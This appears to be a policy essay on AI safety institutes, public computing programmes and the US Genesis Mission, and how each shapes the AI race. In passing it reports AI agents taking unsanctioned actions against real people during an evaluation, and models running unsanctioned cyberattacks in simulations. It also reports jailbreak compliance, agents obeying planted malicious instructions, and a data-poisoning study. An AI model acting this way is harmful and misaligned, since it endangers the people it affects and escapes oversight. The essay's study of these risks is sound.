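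*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think developers have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. An institute that examines a model shortly before release could miss this. In November 2026, the British institute told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). This evidence doesn't prove that the institutes have failed, since companies might have been more careless without them.

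There is also a theoretical reason to expect only a modest effect. Free tests make taking care cheaper, but a company that waits for the results may still lose ground to one that does not. The legal powers the committee proposes would address this more directly, because a delay that applied to every company would leave none of them behind. But the powers would cover only companies within reach of British law, and the committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models.

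Testing adds some danger of its own, because finding out what a dangerous system can do requires letting it try. The AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation in 2026. It has since changed its security arrangements and says that work remains. Nuclear research had a similar problem, since the experiments that improved monitoring were themselves explosions.

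### When safety research makes better products

A safety method can feed a race if it also makes AI systems more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which did not come from a government institute. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write down. Their method worked as follows:

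1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer.
3. The system practises until it scores well according to that second model.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, though a backflip would be very difficult to specify in a formula. The researchers presented the method as a step towards safer AI, since a badly specified goal can lead a system to do something harmful.

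OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In tests it published in 2022, people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was also better at following instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November and set off a commercial race.

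This example shows that a finding can reduce one danger, such as models ignoring their instructions, while greatly increasing the reward for building larger models. It would be wrong to conclude that safety researchers caused the race. Christiano argued in 2023 that the work was still worth doing, partly because companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful. They had strong commercial reasons to look.

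Ren, Basart and colleagues examined the connection more broadly in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of language models standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, combined each model's results into one capability score, and checked how closely these scores tracked results on safety tests. More capable models did much better on many safety tests, including ones for truthfulness and moral judgement. But they scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge, because they also knew more dangerous things.

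These correlations show that some "safety" tests partly measure capability, not that safety research raises capability. A company can therefore improve its score on these tests simply by building a bigger model. Public money spent on raising such scores would mostly pay for what companies were going to do anyway. It would probably do more good if spent on problems that stay the same or get worse as models improve.

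The AI Security Institute found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is one behaviour in one company's models, but it is a reason not to assume that the trade-off between safety and performance will stay weak just because better chatbots are also more polite.

Blomquist and colleagues call the general problem "safety-capability entanglement". They add that the reverse can also happen, because some safety measures may work only with very capable AI. An institute that needs the best models for its research depends on the companies it is supposed to check. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will get up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury.

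### Evaluations as advertisements

When a government tests how dangerous a model is, it also measures how capable the model is. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute reported that this was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the same simulation, The Decoder ran the headline *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, presenting a warning to network owners as a competition between two companies.

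The same thing could happen with the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its main finding is that both models could on their own break into a well-protected simulated company network whose designers had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what ordinary users can do.

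Organisations that run computer networks need to know this, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told them to act on it. Competitors also learn how far OpenAI has got, which can raise the risk of disaster in a close race. The added effect is probably small for companies, which already publish their own scores and can pay to use a rival's model once it is out. It may be larger for governments, because officials who would dismiss a company's boast might take the same claim seriously from another government's laboratory.

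An institute could reduce the problem by reporting what defenders should do and whether a model crossed a danger threshold, without comparing the model with named rivals. That would make the results less useful to researchers who want to track progress, and journalists might make the comparison themselves.

Publishing information about how careful each company is would help more, but a cyber test does not reveal this. The institute's work on internal monitors comes much closer to revealing it. If companies agreed to let the institute report how well each one monitors its own systems, they could all see how much care the others were taking.

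### Testing a rival's models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest test of whether one institute can serve both safety and national competition. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions planted for them to encounter.

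Anyone considering DeepSeek's models would want to know the safety results, and DeepSeek could use them to improve the models. But the evaluation also covered performance, cost and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. The Commerce Department used the safety tests to promote American products when its secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

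The two purposes affect which questions an institute asks and which results a minister promotes, but they do not make the institute's figures false. A reader can check for this influence by seeing whether the institute applies the same tests to domestic models, publishes enough of its method for others to repeat them, and gives equal prominence to results that embarrass its own side. Outsiders can rerun tests on DeepSeek's models without permission because DeepSeek releases their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They cannot retest closed American models as thoroughly.

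CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model's cyber capabilities and found that it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, the British and American institutes jointly reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

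People can draw opposite conclusions from these findings. An American official who feared that China was ahead might relax on learning that Chinese models trail by several months. An official who had assumed a comfortable lead could use the shrinking gap to ask for more money, much as DARPA's leaders did with Japan. Britain's participation probably makes the results more credible to its allies, but it may also make Chinese companies less willing to treat the British institute as neutral.

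An institute can find real flaws in AI models while also serving as an instrument of competition, but it will struggle to be a trusted intermediary too. It can test an open model without the developer's cooperation, but it needs that cooperation to inspect an unreleased one, and no company will volunteer for an inspection if it expects a foreign minister to use the results against it.

Britain has a milder version of the same conflict. The package that gives the AI Security Institute £120 million also adds £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies. The Commons committee hopes Britain can export AI testing services. That gives the country a commercial interest in high safety standards, which is better than an interest in low ones, though foreign companies may suspect that the standards favour British testers.

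### What rival states can share

A simple calculation suggests when a state should give a safety method to its rival. Take the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' model: 1 for a state's own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, where *e* is enmity. Suppose that sharing a method turns a disaster caused by the rival into a safe success for the rival in 2 cases out of 100. The method also makes the rival's AI more useful, so in 3 cases out of 100 the rival succeeds in place of the state. Sharing pays if

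0.02(1 − *e*) > 0.03*e*,

which means that *e* must be below 0.4. If the method does nothing for performance, the right-hand side is zero and sharing pays whenever a rival's success is better than a disaster. The calculation leaves out risk compensation, which could cancel the benefit.

Much therefore depends on how far a finding helps the rival to compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. The same criteria can be used to judge other kinds of finding.

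| Finding | Help to a rival's products | Main danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical methods for reading test results | Very little | Very little |
| Instruments for verifying an agreement | Very little | Inspectors may see trade or military secrets |
| Ways to keep dangerous material out of training data | Little | The list of what to remove could guide an attacker |
| Reports of accidents | Some | They may reveal what a developer is building |
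| Flaws in a particular system's safeguards | Little | Attackers may use them before the developer repairs them |
| Training methods that make models follow instructions | A lot | The rival gets a better product |

Filtering training data looks particularly suitable because it removes a capability instead of adding one. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that filtering worked well as a safeguard for open protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. Flaws in safeguards need more care, so an institute can tell the developer privately, wait for the fix, and then publish the general lesson.

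Some people object to sharing on security grounds. Joint projects can show each side who the other's best researchers are and what they are working on, and a method that looks harmless today may later prove valuable, as human feedback did. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge the tension between spreading safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with military uses. A cautious government might therefore share results but not software or staff.

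Others worry that calling safety a "global public good" makes it everybody's responsibility, which may let the few companies and governments that create most of the danger avoid responsibility for it. Blomquist and colleagues want cooperation that keeps the leading developers accountable. They also warn that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries that had no part in the race and want to use AI for development.

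A powerful state might fund safety research on its own, without an agreement, because it would benefit enough to justify the whole cost. Other countries would get the findings free. According to Blomquist and colleagues, this could work for some goods, but powerful states acting separately may also provoke each other into racing. An American safety programme partly meant to secure American dominance of standards is a plausible example.

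Britain is trying a more collective approach. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office offers the institute's expertise to other countries and proposes an agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. The institute is to publish proposed international standards first. To accept those standards, Chinese developers will need some assurance that the testers who apply them are not also compiling the next comparison of Chinese and American models.

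## Does public computing power bring more competitors into AI?

Like AI safety institutes, university scientists who want to work on the largest AI models depend on AI companies, because the work takes more computing power than almost any university owns. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and the research organisation Epoch AI did not identify any from academia. The United States, Britain and the European Union now let scientists and small companies use public supercomputers. Some of this use supports safety research that companies neglect, but some could help new companies join the race.

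### How to get time on a public computer

The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools machines from federal agencies and companies. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe how an application works:

1. The applicant sends a short proposal that calculates how much compute the project needs.
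2. At least two reviewers judge whether the plan is feasible, whether the team is ready and whether the project fits the programme's focus areas.
3. A committee matches the chosen projects to particular machines, sometimes giving them less time than they asked for.
4. The applicant gets an answer within three months and has 12 months to use the time.
5. The team reports on its progress and makes its results openly available.

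Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the matching committee, so companies that donate compute can see what academics plan to do with it. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to stay hidden from those companies.

In Britain's 2026 *AI open access call*, each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers and choose partly at random among the competitive ones. Researchers could use this partial lottery to compare projects that won with similar ones that lost, much as Azoulay and colleagues did for medical grants, and count how many led to new companies or safety findings. It is too early for results, because the first projects could not start until late August 2026.

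### What the programmes are for

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire two years later, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but the government is making it permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre jointly with a computing centre in Texas. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the operations centre's tasks include building a single website for users, training them and coordinating the organisations that supply machines. The paper also describes the centre as aligned with the Genesis Mission.

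That award, $7 million a year, pays for coordination. NAIRR's compute comes from existing public supercomputers and from donations. The call for proposals, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out spending the award on research projects or on the machines that researchers use.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has a stronger commercial purpose. The government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, links it to economic growth as well as research. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. In its first year, Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. In Cambridge, a newer machine called Zenith replaced Dawn.

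Europe's AI factories are public supercomputing centres that also offer training and technical help. They give priority to start-ups and other small companies, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the European supercomputing partnership that runs the programme. OpenMined's *Two Years In* counts 19 sites chosen for the programme.

| | NAIRR | UK AI Research Resource | European AI factories |
|---|---|---|---|
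| Main purpose | Research, training and national competitiveness | AI for science and economic growth | AI start-ups, small companies and science |
| Size | About 1,360 recent Nvidia chips, plus older ones | 5,448 recent Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, plus Zenith | 19 sites, with new or upgraded supercomputers |
| Users | US-based researchers and teachers, and some companies | UK-based researchers and companies | Researchers, public bodies and companies in the EU and associated countries |
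| Main conditions | Open results | Benefits to the UK; companies share the costs | Free for small AI companies; industrial users that don't qualify can pay |

These programmes treat companies differently. In the British call, compute could make up at most 45 percent of a small company's costs for developing a product, and 35 percent of a medium-sized company's. A small company with a £1 million project could get up to £450,000 of compute if it paid the other £550,000. Requiring companies to pay a share reduces the risk that public compute replaces private spending, though a company might have planned to spend its share anyway.

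European companies can start much faster. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers them up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval in four working days. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip most AI developers use. Larger projects apply through a separate process. EuroHPC JU (2025) allows industrial users up to 30 percent of its share of the machines' time, so most of that share remains available for scientific research.

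### How large the programmes are

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the first machines in the NAIRR pilot had about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. One supercomputer, Summit, accounted for 87.5 percent of this and was due to retire that October. NAIRR has since added newer machines. The slides by Dahan and colleagues list five, with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips, which NAIRR shares with other scientific users.

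Frontier developers use far more computing power than public systems provide. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. If Anthropic takes them all, it will have about 180 chips for every one in Isambard-AI and 700 for every one of NAIRR's newest chips. These ratios are rough because the chips differ in speed, and they leave out the chips Anthropic gets from other suppliers.

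OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a useful benchmark for what public compute could achieve. CSET's estimates imply that training it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. The comparisons below assume that a public machine with chips like the H100 runs at 40 percent of the chips' top speed.

| Public compute | Share of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|
| One million GPU hours | 7% |
| Largest award in Britain's 2026 science call (1.4 million GPU hours) | 10% |
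| All the time on specified machines that NAIRR had allocated by mid-2024, at full speed | 15% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | About 330% |

Isambard-AI could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about four months if the government gave one team the whole machine. Instead, the government divides it among hundreds of projects. The largest award in the science call equals 160 chips running for a year. Public compute is too small to match a frontier developer in 2026, but large enough to train a model comparable to a good older one. The way a government allocates compute matters as much as the total.

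Britain plans to expand its public computing programme at least twentyfold between 2025 and 2030. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would grow twentyfold in less than two years, so Britain's programme would fall further behind even with the planned expansion.

The gigafactories that the European Commission proposed in 2025 would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In January 2026, the Council of the EU changed EuroHPC's rules to let it set them up. A developer with most of one gigafactory's chips could be a serious competitor.

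Demand for public computing power already exceeds supply. According to OpenMined's *One Year In*, researchers asked NAIRR for nearly 100 million GPU hours in its first year, enough to keep more than 11,000 chips busy all year. People may ask for more than they need when it is free, but Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* describes a shortage of chips as the limiting factor for both new and experienced users.

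### How much goes to safety

None of the three programmes appears to publish how it divides its compute between safety research, applications and work on general capability. NAIRR lists its projects and their allocations, so someone could classify them, but the result would depend on difficult judgements. For example, a project that explains how a language model works internally may help people control it or make it more capable.

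Safety seems to have become less prominent among NAIRR's stated priorities. In 2024, CSET described the pilot as particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The first 35 projects included work on AI safety, deepfake detection and medical diagnosis, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). By January 2026, "interpretability, security and trust" shared one of six focus areas with AI methods for scientific discovery. The other areas included open-source tools, training, and faster science through automation.

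Five projects that NSF chose to feature in *NAIRR at 2 years* show the range:

- One team found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code.
- Another is building a service that lets scientists examine the internal computations of large language models.
- Two apply AI to crop pests and to planning cancer treatment.
- The last tests how well AI systems can tie and untie knots in a simulation.

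Two of these five clearly concern safety, but agencies choose such examples for publicity, so they are a poor guide to the programme as a whole.

Britain's 2026 science call does not include AI safety among its six priority areas, which range from fusion energy to medical research. Instead, the government planned to give dedicated access to public compute to the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the institute used Isambard-AI for a joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The study examined data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training data. The researchers found that about 250 such documents could create a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes, which suggests that large developers cannot rely on the amount of their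 data for protection.

Public compute is well suited to producing this kind of safety knowledge. The research was expensive because it required training many models, but none of them had to be near the frontier, and every developer can use the results. Reserving computing time for safety researchers also spares them from competing with projects that promise cures or economic growth.

Public support can disappear, though, and computing power is little use to a scientist who has lost the money to pay a research team. NSF began to cancel large numbers of grants in April 2025. Government Executive reports that some of the canceled grants were for research on deepfake detection, a topic the government had advertised when it announced NAIRR's first projects a year earlier.

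### How public compute helps competitors

Public compute can help competitors even if nobody uses it to train a frontier model. NAIRR has supported about 6,000 students, and some of them will work for AI companies. Frontier developers can offer the highest salaries, so they will probably hire many of the best, which means that public funding for training students partly subsidizes the leaders. But start-ups also need people who have trained a model before, and few people could have learned to do that without a large computer.

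Open methods may also help the leaders most. Academics who are short of compute often invent more efficient methods, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that some of these later work at larger scale. A frontier developer with hundreds of times as many chips can do more with such a method than its inventors can. But a method that halves the cost of training may determine whether a developer far behind the leaders can afford to try.

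Most recipients of public computing power are not trying to compete with frontier developers. At Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, Feng Liu's group uses NAIRR to develop AI that locates the source of epileptic seizures. Training that had taken a few weeks now takes a few days. Access of this kind lets more people use AI but adds no competitors to the race to build the most capable system. It may even increase the leading developers' sales if scientists build their tools on commercial models.

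Direct support for start-ups is more likely to add competitors. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund offers companies in its portfolio up to one million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about 114 chips running for a year. A company could use them to train a specialised model, such as one for designing drugs, but not a rival to the leading general models. A start-up could still use its early results to attract private investors, and the public compute would then have brought in a competitor at a small fraction of the full cost.

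### A publicly funded model from Switzerland

Apertus shows what a government can get if it concentrates its compute on one model. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, which gives

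6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴.

This is about 30 percent of GPT-4's training compute. It is also about twice the compute the NAIRR pilot had allocated to all its projects on specified machines by mid-2024, even assuming those machines ran at full speed.

The Swiss team published the model's weights and training details, including the data and code. The training data excludes material from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect it, even where the team already had an older copy. About 40 percent of the training text is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which companies have less commercial reason to support.

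Apertus did not bring another competitor to the frontier. It used less compute than a model OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier, and companies that only want the best performance have better options. It may do more to help developers behind the frontier, because most companies that release open-weight models keep their training data secret. Other developers can use those models but cannot easily learn how to make one. The Swiss release gives a university or small company a complete example to follow.

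Open training data also makes the model useful for safety research. A scientist who wants to know why it learned some harmful behaviour can search the documents it was trained on, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models. This openness spreads both safety knowledge and capability, but capability at this scale is already widely available.

### From Chinese public laboratories to companies

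China offers the best evidence that public AI institutions can help produce serious competitors. The Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit laboratory, opened in 2018 with support from the national and city governments. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The model used only some of its parameters for each word, so it was less powerful than one might expect from its size. But through the project, Chinese scientists learned how to build very large models more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

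Some of them took this experience to companies. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the Wu Dao project. He had also helped to found Zhipu, which grew out of his research group in 2019 and became one of China's main AI developers. Yang Zhilin, another scientist who worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot makes the Kimi K3 model that the British and American institutes tested. Tang and Yang both helped write the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the method on which Zhipu based its models. The paper lists Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy among its authors' institutions.

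In Shanghai, a public laboratory and a company worked together more directly. Tang Xiao'ou, who founded the AI company SenseTime, also directed the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in 2023 the two organisations released a language model called InternLM. In 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that specialises in AI safety, also published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI.

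These links show that people and methods moved from public institutions to companies, but the companies might have formed anyway. Zhipu already existed when Wu Dao began, and Chinese technology companies and private investors later put large sums into Zhipu and Moonshot. Tsinghua would have trained able computer scientists without the Beijing Academy. DeepSeek, whose models worried American officials even more, grew out of a hedge fund that bought its own chips. Public laboratories probably brought some Chinese competitors into the race earlier, and with more experience, than private money alone would have.

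The Chinese institutions also brought leading scientists together to build a few large models, whereas NAIRR gives modest amounts of computing time to hundreds of teams with different goals. A government that copies NAIRR should therefore not expect to produce another company like Moonshot.

### The case for a public option

Supporters of public AI argue that governments should offer an alternative to the companies in the race, as public broadcasters do to commercial television. A hospital or school that can use a good public model does not have to accept a company's terms. Scientists with their own computing power can criticise a developer without worrying about losing access to its models. A public model can also set a standard. If Apertus can respect website owners' wishes and disclose its data, companies will find it harder to tell regulators that this is impossible.

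This argument is weaker for frontier models because of the difference in scale. A company can reply that practices that work for a model like Apertus would be too expensive for one that needs far more data. Public developers also can't show how to manage the most dangerous capabilities safely with a model that doesn't have them. Their example is most convincing for practices that don't depend on a model's size, such as publishing test results and telling users where the training data came from.

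A public option is also weaker when it relies on companies' donations. The NAIRR pilot combined public supercomputers with computing time, software and expertise from companies. According to NSF, Nvidia pledged $30 million of support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits. By January 2026, the slides by Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". The companies may have delivered all they promised, but a programme that loses part of its supply when a pledge runs out still leaves its users dependent on those companies.

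Donors can also influence which research is possible. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model. These gifts are useful, but scientists who want to publish something embarrassing about a donor's model may wonder whether they will get more credits. There is no evidence that a donor has punished anyone by withholding them. A bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025 would make NAIRR more permanent by writing it into law, but it would also explicitly let the programme accept private donations, so NAIRR would be no more independent of donors.

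Buying machines outright solves only part of this problem, because most public AI supercomputers use chips from the same few suppliers as frontier developers. Davies and Vipra warn that public spending on compute could entrench the companies that already dominate the market. They recommend protecting public compute programmes from industry lobbying and considering conditions on who may use the machines and how.

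Attaching conditions to public compute could make it better at dampening a race. Assessors for the British call are already asked to consider responsible research, and NAIRR requires open results. Governments could also require anyone who trains a large model on a public computer to test it for dangerous capabilities first and share the test methods. This requirement would resemble the safety contracts that Jensen and colleagues propose. It would bind only the companies that need public compute, and most of those are not building the most dangerous systems.

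### Different effects on leaders and followers

Public compute currently has very little effect on the number of competitors at the frontier. The awards are too small to train a leading model, and a company that can raise billions of dollars has little reason to apply for them. Public programmes affect the leading companies mainly by training people those companies can hire and publishing methods they can use, so the programmes probably speed up development slightly. They may also make development somewhat safer if they produce findings like the data-poisoning result.

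A public model could have more effect on the pressure leading companies feel to race if it were nearly as good as theirs. Suppose that a company can earn $10 million a month from a new model until somebody releases an equally good one for free. If a public laboratory will do so in 12 months regardless of what the company does, delaying the company's release by three months for safety tests loses it three months of sales, or $30 million. But if the laboratory needs 12 months after the release to reproduce the company's model, the delay only postpones the sales. A public project that copies the leader's model therefore creates less pressure to hurry than one that releases on its own schedule.

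Apertus fits neither case, because free models from Chinese companies are already much closer to the frontier than it is. Those models limit what the leading companies can charge for older capabilities, so a weaker public model puts almost no further pressure on prices.

Public compute matters more among followers. It lets university groups and small companies train models they could not otherwise afford, and it can give a country its first team with experience of building one. In many fields, such as medical imaging, this extra competition is welcome because an accident would harm relatively few people and regulators already check the products. The competition is more worrying in fields where a modest model could help someone cause great harm, for example by designing dangerous proteins. In those fields, the number of capable developers matters even if none is near the frontier, and a programme's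 rules about whom it supports and what they may publish become more important than its size.

A gigafactory could support a thousand followers or one new competitor near the frontier, depending on how Europe allocates its chips. If Europe divided 100,000 chips among 1,000 projects, each would have 100, and the result would look much like the existing programmes on a larger scale. If it gave them all to one company or to a joint European laboratory for a year, that developer could do about 60 times the computing that went into GPT-4.

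## Do national AI research programmes provoke rival programmes?

A large public programme can affect a race before it produces anything, because other governments may see it as a challenge and respond with their own. In the early 1980s, promoters of new computing programmes in the United States and Europe pointed to a Japanese project that had no results yet. The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025, shows that this still happens.

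### What the Genesis Mission is

The Genesis Mission is an American attempt to speed up science with AI. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump put the Department of Energy in charge and told it to build the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is meant to connect the supercomputers of the department's 17 national laboratories with commercial cloud computing, government data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems for it to work on and 270 days to try to show it working on one of them. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

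Much of this was less new than it sounded. The order committed no money. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported that the first $320 million of awards appeared to mix new projects with ones the department had already planned, some since 2024. IFP, an American think tank, found that the 26 challenges the department chose in February 2026 came largely from existing work at the laboratories. The Biden administration had proposed a similar programme, which never got beyond planning.

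The programme has since spread across the government. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies, including NASA and the health and defence departments, but does not separate new money from existing budgets. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the number of challenges rose from 26 to 33 and that 342 organisations got access to the shared platform. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from companies and other partners. These include cash, computing credits, access to AI models and scientists' time, so the total depends partly on how the partners value their own products.

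Trump asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support Genesis, but a House subcommittee left the money out of its spending bill. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) describes significant budget cuts at the agencies that lead the work. A year after the launch, Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, denied reports that his office had diverted other research money to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

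### Science, weapons and AI companies

IFP sorts the original 26 challenges by purpose. Eight concern basic science, seven aim to cut costs, six concern national security and three concern manufacturing. The other two are about building data centres and digitising old nuclear records.

Foreign governments have little to fear from most of this work. Physicists want to run particle accelerators more efficiently, and engineers want to plan the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster. If they publish their results, other countries can use them too.

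The security challenges are more mixed. One aims to shorten the time between designing and producing new nuclear weapons, and another to speed up the approval of materials for them. The list from July 2026 adds the design and testing of conventional weapon components. But two of the original challenges could help restrain an arms race. In one, researchers will combine satellite images with other data to detect signs of secret nuclear weapons work, and in the other they will trace nuclear material to its source. Both are verification research, like the seismology DARPA paid for in the 1960s.

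The nuclear weapons agency runs the security challenges separately, but slides from the Department of Energy show that the agency's laboratories help build the same platform that civilian scientists will use. A foreign analyst would find it hard to tell how much of the platform's capacity goes to weapons.

AI companies also play a large part in Genesis. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia among the signatories. The agreements are memorandums, which are looser than contracts. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as an agreement to explore further work together. According to IFP, Genesis consortium members are expected to contribute computing power, use of their models or expertise in return for access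 to the department's data, scientists and facilities.

The data and the scientists are probably worth more to a frontier developer than the money. The partners' $800 million is less than 1 percent of the more than $100 billion that IFP says industry has invested in new data centres. Scientific data could help companies train models that are better at physics and chemistry, and government scientists who get used to a company's model may keep buying it.

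One part of Genesis is closer to frontier developers' own work. In December 2025, Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for a consortium that aims to build self-improving AI models for science. The department's slides show one team for "AI Self Improvement" and another for safety and security. If the first team finds a method that works outside science, companies could use it to develop more capable AI. But frontier developers are already working on the same problem, and $30 million is very little by their standards.

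Genesis therefore adds only modestly to what the leading developers can do. Any large effect it has on the AI race is more likely to come from how other governments react.

### Official race language

Officials have described Genesis in competitive and military terms that other governments could react to. Trump's order begins with the statement that "America is in a race for global technology dominance" and compares Genesis with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives one purpose of Genesis as "to win and stay ahead in the AI race". In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), the official responsible for nuclear security mentions "modernizing our nuclear deterrent" as one use of AI.

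The order does not name a rival, but Liu reports that the administration has framed Genesis as part of a competition with China. Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that AI could make some research tasks 100 to 10,000 times faster. He said that if an adversary adopted it faster, "they won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". The argument is poor because a laboratory that runs one kind of simulation 1,000 times faster still has to do experiments and build things at the old speed.

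Gil was speaking to legislators who control his budget, much as DARPA's leaders were when they cited Japan. Other governments can read his testimony and may take its language more seriously than Congress has.

### How other governments reacted

The best evidence of a reaction to Genesis would be a government that cites it, changes its budget or brings forward its plans.

| | Main plans | Timing | Link to Genesis |
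|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | K-Moonshot | First half of 2026 | Officials call it a Korean Genesis Mission |
| Japan | AI for science policy, then joint research with the United States | Discussions from May 2025, agreement in June 2026 | Officials cite Genesis among other programmes, then join it |
| European Union | RAISE, a shared resource for AI in science | October and November 2025 | None, because it came first |
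| China | AI for science programme, then AI+ | March 2023 and August 2025 | None, because they came first |

South Korea's reaction is the clearest. In January 2026, its government was planning a strategy "for the Korean Genesis Mission", according to Financial News' *Government Launches Cross-Ministerial AX Council* (2026). The resulting programme, K-Moonshot, has the same goal as the Genesis Mission, to double research productivity, but by 2030 instead of within a decade. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Launches Its Own 'Genesis Mission'* reports that the government will reserve about 8,000 advanced chips for K-Moonshot and expects its projects to cost about 500 billion won in the following year. Some of those projects were already in preparation, and 500 billion won is about 5 percent of the 9.9 trillion won the government was investing in AI in 2026.

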